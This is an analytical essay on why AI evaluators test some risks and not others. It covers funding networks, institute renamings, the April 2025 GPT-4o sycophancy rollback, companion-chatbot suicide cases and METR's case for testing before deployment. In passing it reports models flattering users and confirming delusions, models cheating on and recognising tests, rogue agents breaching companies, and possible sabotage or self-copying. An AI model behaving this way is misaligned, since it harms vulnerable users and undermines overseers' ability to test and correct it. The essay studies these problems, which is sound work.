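Expectations can also reach companies through the people they hire. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI belong to what sociologists call an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. This community grew out of the study of risks to human survival and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It passes on its expectations in four main ways: web forums and career advisers bring in students, forecasts estimate when the dangers could arrive, research papers turn them into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on those problems.

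Money can shape expectations about AI as well as follow them. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform or change its own assumptions about the future of AI. After Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt, Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that they would very probably never be paid and suggested that contestants enter Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

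People also carry ideas between organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR hired from frontier developers, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became head of safety at the American government's institute. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who ran the 2023 call for proposals and later co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's perplexity figures. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in the call. Transformer also reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

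These connections show how an expectation could spread from a forum to a funder to a government test, but not how often this happens. People who already fear advanced AI are likely to seek jobs at METR, so an evaluator's beliefs may come before the funding and the friendships. To find out which came first, a researcher would have to follow people from before they joined.

Even the name of the field may influence what people work on. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find appeal in the simple view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. This would include testing for bias. But they argue that researchers and organisations in the field often talk about it in ways that conflict with this view. A student who asks how to work in AI safety may therefore hear little about bias, even if nobody has decided that bias is unimportant.

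### What companies have reason to test

Developers run most of the evaluations in system cards, and they have customers to consider. In autumn 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why evaluators test and report social impacts. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation.

A model designer at an American company said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxic output because their risk managers already think about damage to reputation, and that bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. This would explain why developers report on sensitive content more often than on any other social impact. An interviewee in Canada said that the environment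 had become a touchy subject and that companies left it out of their reports to avoid looking bad.

The interviews leave room for other explanations. Before asking for reasons, the interviewers showed people charts of reporting trends, and most people who see a decline can think of a plausible cause. The interview guide listed time, legal risk, harm to reputation and lack of resources as possible barriers, but not expectations about future AI. All the questions concerned social impacts, so the answers cannot explain why the same companies pay for tests of biological weapons risks, even though few customers would ask for such tests.

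Publication rules can affect research before it begins. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but it fits the Canadian interviewee's explanation. It also suggests that developers may sometimes not run a test because they do not want the result.

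Developers can also influence outside testing by choosing who does it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because 211 of the sources that Reuel and colleagues examined came only from third parties, and many of those researchers needed nobody's permission. The claim is more accurate for tests before release, when outsiders can use a model only if the developer lets them.

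### New names for the government institutes

Politics seems the obvious explanation for the British government's changes to its AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's message with recent calls to be less risk-averse about AI.

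The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections, including one from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. But Kyle also said that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, it had been doing little about bias anyway and the new name removed few tests, although the name did make it harder for staff to start testing for bias.

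The new remit covered present harms as well as future ones. Kyle dropped one present harm and added others that fitted the word "security" better. Criminals already use AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse, and the institute gained a team to study such crimes.

Ten days later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave several reasons for the change: the public expected such an institute to work on security, the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and Britain had to prepare for future risks, including the possibility that models themselves would become a danger. The minister's explanation therefore combines politics, test results and expectations. Kyle added that the department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias.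 That is different from testing the newest models for bias before release.

The name of the US AI Safety Institute has changed twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

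People disagreed about how much the first change mattered. Carvao (2025) thought it shifted the focus from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission stayed the same under the new name.

Each of them was right about a different part of the work. CAISI's goals changed, and in March NIST (2026) listed them as spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting and securely deploying American systems. But the dangers on its list hardly changed. Before the first renaming, the institute had set up a taskforce with defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies to test models for national-security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* now carries a note that the taskforce has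 continued to expand under CAISI. NIST says the renamed centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The new administration seems to have changed which models the centre examines more than which dangers it tests for. The centre's remit includes assessing the systems of America's adversaries, and NIST has published an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Although the centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, it has promised to concentrate on risks that people can already demonstrate.

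### Risks with a ready score

Evaluators may also test a risk simply because they know how to. One company interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other social impacts, at least within a given culture. Another called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming". Developers rarely report on the working conditions of data labellers, partly because nobody has a reliable method for comparing them. OpenAI's rule that a danger must be measurable also favours risks that are easier to measure.

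The cheapest tests are those that a computer can mark, such as a typical hacking exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of hidden text. Other tasks need experts to judge the answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public institutes with special programmes to recruit and pay these experts, and suggests that current wages may be too low for the social value of their work. Until someone pays for expert judges, evaluators have a reason to prefer questions with one right answer.

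Companies sometimes supply the government with ready-made benchmarks. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISSI. Chemical weapons were already one of the government's priorities, so in this case concern about the risk came before the convenient test.

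### Checking the explanations against dates

Each explanation predicts something different about when testing should change.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Expectations | Evaluators test for a danger before it has hurt anyone, and change their tests when forecasts change. |
| Commercial interest | Developers test what customers and the law demand, and stop reporting results that make them look bad. |
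| Politics | Testing changes soon after a government or its priorities change, whatever has happened in AI. |
| Ease of measurement | Evaluators start with risks that have a ready score, and avoid those that need a new method. |

Expectations seem to explain METR's early tests for self-copying best. Models failed the tests badly, no law required them, evaluators had to invent the tasks, and customers are unlikely to have asked for them. Barnes gave convenience as one reason for choosing them, but running an existing benchmark would have been easier. RE-Bench was not convenient either, because it required hours of work by human experts.

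Environmental reporting counts against the view that ease of measurement decides what is tested. Developers can estimate the electricity a model uses, and many once published such figures. In Reuel and colleagues' survey, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 out of 3 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, although the method had not become harder. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that period and competition intensified, so a commercial explanation is plausible. Politics explains this fall less well, because Donald Trump did not return to office until January 2025. The average fell again that quarter, to 0.21 from 0.79 in the last quarter of 2024.

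The first decline may have come partly from a change in who was releasing models, since universities and non-profits tend to report more about the environment than companies do. But individual developers also reported less over time, so that change probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

The scores for bias fit the political explanation even less well. The model designer told the interviewers that the company downplayed bias because of the "current political climate". But the average score had already dropped from 0.87 to 0.23 between the second and third quarters of 2024, before the American election, and it rebounded in the third quarter of 2025, when the interviews began. Politics may well have changed what that company published, but it doesn't explain the timing across the field.

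Expectations do less well with persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, although both companies expected AGI.

Some changes in testing follow accidents. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The timing alone does not show that the breaches led to the framework, because officials may already have been working on it. Outsiders also could not compare the tests with what went wrong, because the government had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

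### Where the explanations cannot be told apart

Evaluators give hacking a lot of attention, as all four explanations predict. People expect AI to become very good at it, companies don't want to sell a product that breaks into their customers' systems, governments see a threat to national security, and computers can score the tests. More evidence that evaluators test for hacking therefore won't help us choose between the explanations. Environmental harm and self-copying are more useful cases because the explanations make different predictions about them.

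Tests for biological weapons risks are expensive and do little to sell a chatbot, so the reasons for running them are more likely to be expectations and politics. These are hard to separate. A government may care about biological weapons because it expects AI to make them easier to build, and a company may test for them because it expects a law. The company's employees might not know whether concern about the risk or the prospect of a law came first.

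The effect of money is also hard to separate from the effect of expectations. Open Philanthropy has written that transformative AI may arrive in the coming decades. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, now includes a note that more staff will look for gaps that may be critical to navigating transformative AI. When such a funder pays for a test, its money and its expectations both favor that test. A researcher could separate the two effects only by finding evaluators who took the money or shared the expectation, but not both.

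Critics of tests for distant dangers also have funders. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues acknowledge support for individual researchers from Responsible AI UK, the German research ministry, a Danish research centre and a Google fellowship. These sources are more varied than a single foundation, but one of them, Google, develops models that appear in the survey of social impacts.

The critics have expectations too, because choosing to study present harms involves an assumption about the future, although evaluators rarely have to state it in a grant application. Someone who spends two years studying how a chatbot affects its users has to expect that people will still be using something similar when the results come out. Much of that work will be out of date by then if AI changes as fast as Kokotajlo's group thinks, but it will be useful for a long time if Narayanan is right that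 AI is a normal technology.

A change in how evaluators are funded could provide better evidence of whether money or expectations decide what they test. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for independent assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund. This would change the source of the money but leave most evaluators' expectations as they were. If evaluators kept testing for the same dangers, their old funders' preferences had probably mattered less than the list of grants suggests.

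## Does testing for future dangers leave present harms unmeasured?

The complaint that speculation draws attention away from real problems predates chatbots. In the 2000s, philosophers debated what nanotechnology might do to human beings. They asked whether people would have a right to brain implants that improved memory, and whether opposing research on ageing meant letting people die. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that this debate wasted ethical concern and made remote possibilities look like forecasts.

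### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann called the fault the "if and then" syndrome. A speaker begins with a breakthrough that might be possible, such as medicine that extends life indefinitely, then moves to a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the speaker is treating the breakthrough as certain.

One example came from the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that selecting letters by concentrating and transmitting a thought are different achievements, so there was no single trend to extend. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute,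 roughly half the speed of conversation. The projected date was too early, but the idea was less fanciful than it had seemed. Nordmann's distinction still held, since both implants decoded attempts to speak rather than thoughts.

Nordmann's second objection was that ethical concern is scarce. While ethicists discussed mind-reading machines, surgeons were already treating tremors and depression with brain electrodes that could change a person's mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann and Rip, the sociologist who had traced the rise of membrane technology with van Lente, developed the point in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). Defenders of speculation said that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the work ethicists could have done instead. They gave the example of devices that monitor patients remotely,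 which had received little attention even though they were likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

Nordmann accepted some concern about the future. He approved of how people had responded to global warming, because they first convinced themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. Roache argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most for the things we value, and that even a very unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban speculation, but it is less helpful to someone with limited time, who still has to estimate how likely the outcome is and compare it with everything else that needs doing.

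Armin Grunwald accepted more of the criticism. In a 2010 article and a later book chapter, he argued that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, but that people who speculate must say what kind of knowledge supports their picture of the future. He also thought they should stop calling the result applied ethics, and proposed the name "explorative philosophy". In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) defend speculative work in their own field, where they fear that a uniform demand for practical impact could restrict it too much.

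### From nanotechnology to AI testing

Researchers' time is at least as scarce in AI testing as in philosophy, but evaluators are more specialised than ethicists. A philosopher can switch from studying brain implants to studying remote monitoring within a few months, whereas a virologist who tests models for help with biological weapons would not be an obvious choice to study bias in hiring. The shortage of time therefore matters most within a single team of generalists, and less across the field as a whole.

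The slide from "if" to "then" is less of a problem here, because a capability test checks whether the "if" is true. METR tested whether models could copy themselves instead of assuming it and discussing the consequences, and the models of early 2024 failed. Nordmann and Rip had asked for "reality checks" on predictions, and METR's test is one. The slide can still happen when people interpret the results, for example if they treat success on a small research task as proof that AI can run a laboratory. Extending a line through perplexity scores also carries some of the same risk as extending the line from 2 bits to 40.

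Nordmann's charge that the imagined future is incredible has held up poorly for AI, one of his own examples. He criticised Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take the possibility seriously. Twenty years later, 2050 is one of the more cautious forecasts for AGI, and Bostrom's claim looks modest. Nordmann's demand for evidence was nonetheless reasonable, and evaluators can now supply some.

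### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint became prominent in AI in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public, takes issue with that editorial. Critics who make this complaint about testing usually combine three claims:

- Evaluators do too little testing for present harms.
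- Evaluators put more effort into future dangers.
- Evaluators do too little testing for present harms *because* they put so much effort into future dangers.

Crowding out means that testing for future dangers causes evaluators to test less for present harms. Evaluators could neglect present harms and spend far more on future dangers without any crowding out, if the people and money used for weapons tests would never have gone to tests for bias.

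There is fairly good evidence that evaluators neglect present harms. Most release reports contain nothing on bias or privacy, and several large developers publish less about social impacts than they once did. The cases of ChatGPT and companion chatbots, described below, are more direct evidence, because a very large number of people encountered harmful behavior before the developer had a test for it.

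It is harder to say whether future dangers get more effort, because developers do not publish the hours they spend on each risk. Philanthropic funding does not settle the question either. Coefficient Giving's $205 million for groups concerned with transformative AI is close to the more than $200 million that ten American foundations said in November 2023 they intended to give to work on AI's present harms. The foundations set no timetable, and only part of either sum pays for tests. Companies' release rules are clearer evidence of priority. OpenAI's account of its procedures shows that in early 2025 a worrying result could stop a release for only some of the risks it tested.

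The claim that testing for future dangers causes developers to neglect present harms has the least support. Much of the fall in environmental reporting happened before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, so the frameworks cannot explain that part of it. Google had the highest average for social-impact reporting among the best-known developers, and it also has thresholds for more future dangers than some of its rivals. If work on one kind of risk replaced work on the other, we would expect the reverse. This comparison is rough, since a company as rich as Google can afford to do more of both.

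Critics of present harms also seem to have kept their funding after alarm about extinction from AI grew in 2023. That August, a few months after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias. The foundation had given it $570,000 over five years in 2021. Foundations plan such grants months ahead, so cuts could have come later, and funding an advocacy group is not the same as testing AI systems for present harms.

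### Days instead of weeks

Crowding out is most plausible where a small team has to test a model in a fixed time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Developers often made them share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. The testers quickly reached the cap and could not run large or thorough tests in the time they had.

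The tests were also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when someone was testing them. Evaluators presumably now need more hours to reach the same confidence in a result.

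A team with three days and a capped connection cannot test everything, so time spent testing for hacking leaves less time for other tests, which would often be for another dangerous capability. Many researchers who study bias or hate speech work on models that are already public, so a shorter period of access before release does not affect them. These limits probably force evaluators to choose among future dangers more than they take time away from measuring present harms.

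That could change if outside testing moves earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal testing, so the decision to release it is no longer the important barrier. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models that are still in training. This makes sense for a model that might sabotage its developer, but researchers can't study how a model affects its users until people are using it. If a funder paid for earlier tests by cutting studies of users, testing for future dangers would be crowding out the measurement of present harms, and researchers would know when to look for the effect.

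### Frightening headlines

Hoes and Gilardi found in three survey experiments that stories of AI catastrophe do not distract the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

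Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If existential threats distract people from immediate harms, participants who read about those threats should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines | After correction for multiple tests |
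|---|---|---|
| Capability, February (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Significant |
| Capability, June (1–5 scale) | +0.12 | Not significant |
| Impact, May (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | Just short of significant (*p* = 0.051) |
| Impact, June (1–10 scale) | +0.11 | Not significant |
| Likelihood, May (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | Not significant |
| Likelihood, June (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | Not significant |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently taken them in. Only the drop in perceived impact in May fits the distraction hypothesis, and the larger June survey did not replicate it.

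Unlike evaluators, the participants did not have to choose between risks. They also read only a few headlines once, whereas a researcher at METR or OpenAI may work for years among colleagues who talk mostly about the same subject. A more direct test of the complaint would have working evaluators divide 100 hours among ten risks after reading different forecasts. It would still measure only their intentions, which a manager or funder might overrule.

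### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by 27 April it had decided to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

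OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed models at the time:

1. Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see whether anything seemed wrong. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests could block a release. They mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.
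4. If a model might be at the frontier, OpenAI tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
5. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

None of OpenAI's tests of this version of ChatGPT measured sycophancy. The version did well on the automated tests and even better in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred it to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it every day. Their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

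The warning came from the vibe check, in which staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Either way, the company had a warning and released the model because users liked it.

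The A/B test was a poor way to detect sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured user approval, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release reviews, to let behavioral problems block a launch even when the evidence was hard to quantify, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. The immediate fix was less thorough, because OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic.

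*Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) points out that tests for catastrophic risks could block the launch, but signals about general behavior could not. This is the best support the episode offers for the complaint. OpenAI had decided in advance that some dangers were serious enough to stop a release, and flattery was not among them. People who think of safety mainly as preventing disasters may well see flattery as a question of style.

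But a shortage of testing hours does not explain what happened. OpenAI ran its weapons and cyberattack tests only on models that might be at the frontier, and it does not say whether this update was one of them. Its staff had already noticed the problem, so the decisive failure came after the testing. Anthropic had also developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and adapting it would have taken much less work than inventing one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had started its own sycophancy tests but not finished them.

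Other explanations fit at least as well. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the survey by Strauss and colleagues, blames competition for market share. OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It misjudged how people would use an existing product, an error that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

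Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy. His team had built tests of whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. His support for sycophancy tests is some evidence against the idea that testing for future dangers and testing for present harms are rivals.

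### Young people and companion chatbots

Some OpenAI staff worried about emotional dependence long before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company's language model powered Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some wrote on forums that they needed the companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts.

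Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Some staff thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model, while others said that adults should be free to do as they like. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

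Character.AI's main business was companionship, and its chatbots, which played fictional characters, were popular with teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued it too. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

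Character.AI had no frontier safety framework and was not known for testing whether models could build weapons or escape human control. If such work were the main reason companies neglect harm to users, a company that did little of it should have noticed the harm sooner. Yet Character.AI evidently did not protect its young users in time. This is only one company, but the case suggests that companies can neglect harm to users for reasons unrelated to work on future dangers.

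Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, at the end, gave him practical help. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

OpenAI did test for self-harm, so a missing test doesn't fully explain this case. The company acknowledged after the lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test that scores one reply to one worrying message can miss a failure that develops over weeks. OpenAI later built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable on them.

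OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. In monitoring, at least, the company looked for other present harms, rather than distant dangers, before it looked for distress.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two formal tests. One, for emotional reliance, checks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and the other checks replies to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the 15 August version of GPT-5, which it had released without running these tests, and on the 3 October update. A score of 1 means that no reply broke the company's rules.

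| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent (existing) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions (existing) | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The August version did much worse on the new tests than on the existing ones. We would expect this if developers fix what they measure, but the comparison is not quite fair because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its models were getting wrong. The first scores were therefore bound to be low, and they are a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

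The improvement is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental-health experts found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, though GPT-4o is a different baseline from the August version of GPT-5. The experts agreed only 71–77% of the time across the three subjects they judged, so even a perfect score on an automated test would partly depend on whose judgement the test used.

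OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. The company added both tests to its standard safety testing, and the GPT-5.1 system card confirms that they are now part of the pre-release review. In 2026 OpenAI applied similar tests to its voice models. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode.

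Nearly five years passed between Krueger's informal test and the published ones. In that time OpenAI built a framework for catastrophic dangers and tested many models against it. This could mean that testing for future dangers crowded out testing for present harms. But OpenAI may instead have seen dependence as a matter for its usage policy, or may not have wanted to find problems with a habit that brought customers back.

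### Tests with more than one use

Defenders of work on future dangers can reply that its methods also detect present harms, and sycophancy is their best example. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who later ran Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks, warned about powerful future "sycophant" models that would single-mindedly pursue human approval and might deceive people to win it. In 2022 an Anthropic study tested models for sycophancy alongside a desire to acquire resources and to avoid being shut down. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a later Anthropic study of sycophancy's causes, which found that the models used to imitate human preferences can favour a convincing, flattering answer over a correct one.

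Researchers who feared advanced AI had been studying flattery for several years before ordinary users were complaining about it. OpenAI could have used their work before April 2025. The obstacle was getting a test into the release process, and doing less research into future dangers would not have removed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also covered both future dangers and present harms when they tested each other's models for alignment in the summer of 2025. Each gave the other special access and relaxed some of the usual filters. Techzine (2025) reports that the tests included requests for help with biological weapons and terrorism, and that models were often sycophantic, sometimes confirming a user's delusions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

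The overlap between tests for present harms and tests for future dangers is mostly limited to propensity tests. Flattery, deception and manipulation can harm someone today and could make a much more capable system dangerous, so one test can cover both risks. A test of whether a model can help design a virus doesn't measure bias or loneliness.

Sycophancy tests cannot measure what flattery does to people. OpenAI first studied how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional well-being in 2024, after people who tested a new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The human-sounding voice made no difference, although the researchers had suspected it might be harmful. On average, the people who used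 ChatGPT most fared worst, though the study could not easily show whether heavy use had caused their loneliness or resulted from it.

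## Does testing for present harms leave emerging capabilities unmeasured?

OpenAI could study how ChatGPT affected people's well-being because hundreds of millions of people were already using it. Nobody can study a capability that way before a model has it. This leads to the second complaint, that evaluators who focus on harms they can already observe will learn of a new danger only when it hurts someone.

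### How long a test takes

Much of this complaint comes down to time. Suppose evaluators need *b* months to build a test, and developers and governments need *r* months to act on a bad result, perhaps by adding safeguards or repairing the systems a model could attack. Let *g* be the number of months between the first credible sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Evaluators who start work at the first sign will be in time only if

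*b* + *r* < *g*.

If they wait for the first victim, *g* has already run out.

Building a test can take a long time. About a year passed between Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks and the first government tests that used the results. Evaluators also have to keep replacing tests as models become too capable for them. In July 2026 Cisco told Axios that it had made its own hacking benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

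Emerging capabilities may also cause harm with less warning than present systems do. Chatbots harmed dependent users one at a time over several years, so the early cases could have prompted evaluators to act before the later ones. An engineered epidemic might not follow a series of smaller ones. This difference matters more than whether the harm is permanent. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, whereas a company can retrain a biased hiring tool and contact the applicants it rejected, but some present harms are permanent too, including the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

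Incident records can include harms that have not yet occurred, so it is slightly unfair to say, as people who make this complaint often do, that they contain only what has already happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is a hazard entry from July about weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. But even a hazard entry needs an event to report, and nobody could have filed this one until a model had found the weaknesses.

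The size of *g* depends on how suddenly capabilities emerge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, sees no sudden jump in the latest models. In early 2025 a team of security researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models reached around 80%, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Claude Mythos.

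The forecast was accurate, but a test with a maximum score of 100% is poorly suited to detecting a jump in capability. A rise from 80% to 93% cuts failures from 20 to 7 per 100 tasks, and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's combined index. Evaluators also can't use a forecast of coding scores to predict when a model will be able to break into a company.

### Harm before release

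METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that even a test ready on the day of release may come too late. A powerful AI model could harm outsiders while it is still on its developer's computers, unlike cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users and so can sensibly be tested just before release. Thieves could steal the model, or employees could secretly use it for their own ends. The model might also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

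Training is also harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a public service, but somebody can steal a trained model even if nobody is using it. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before most of their staff began using it. It also asked for better security, monitoring of models used internally, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

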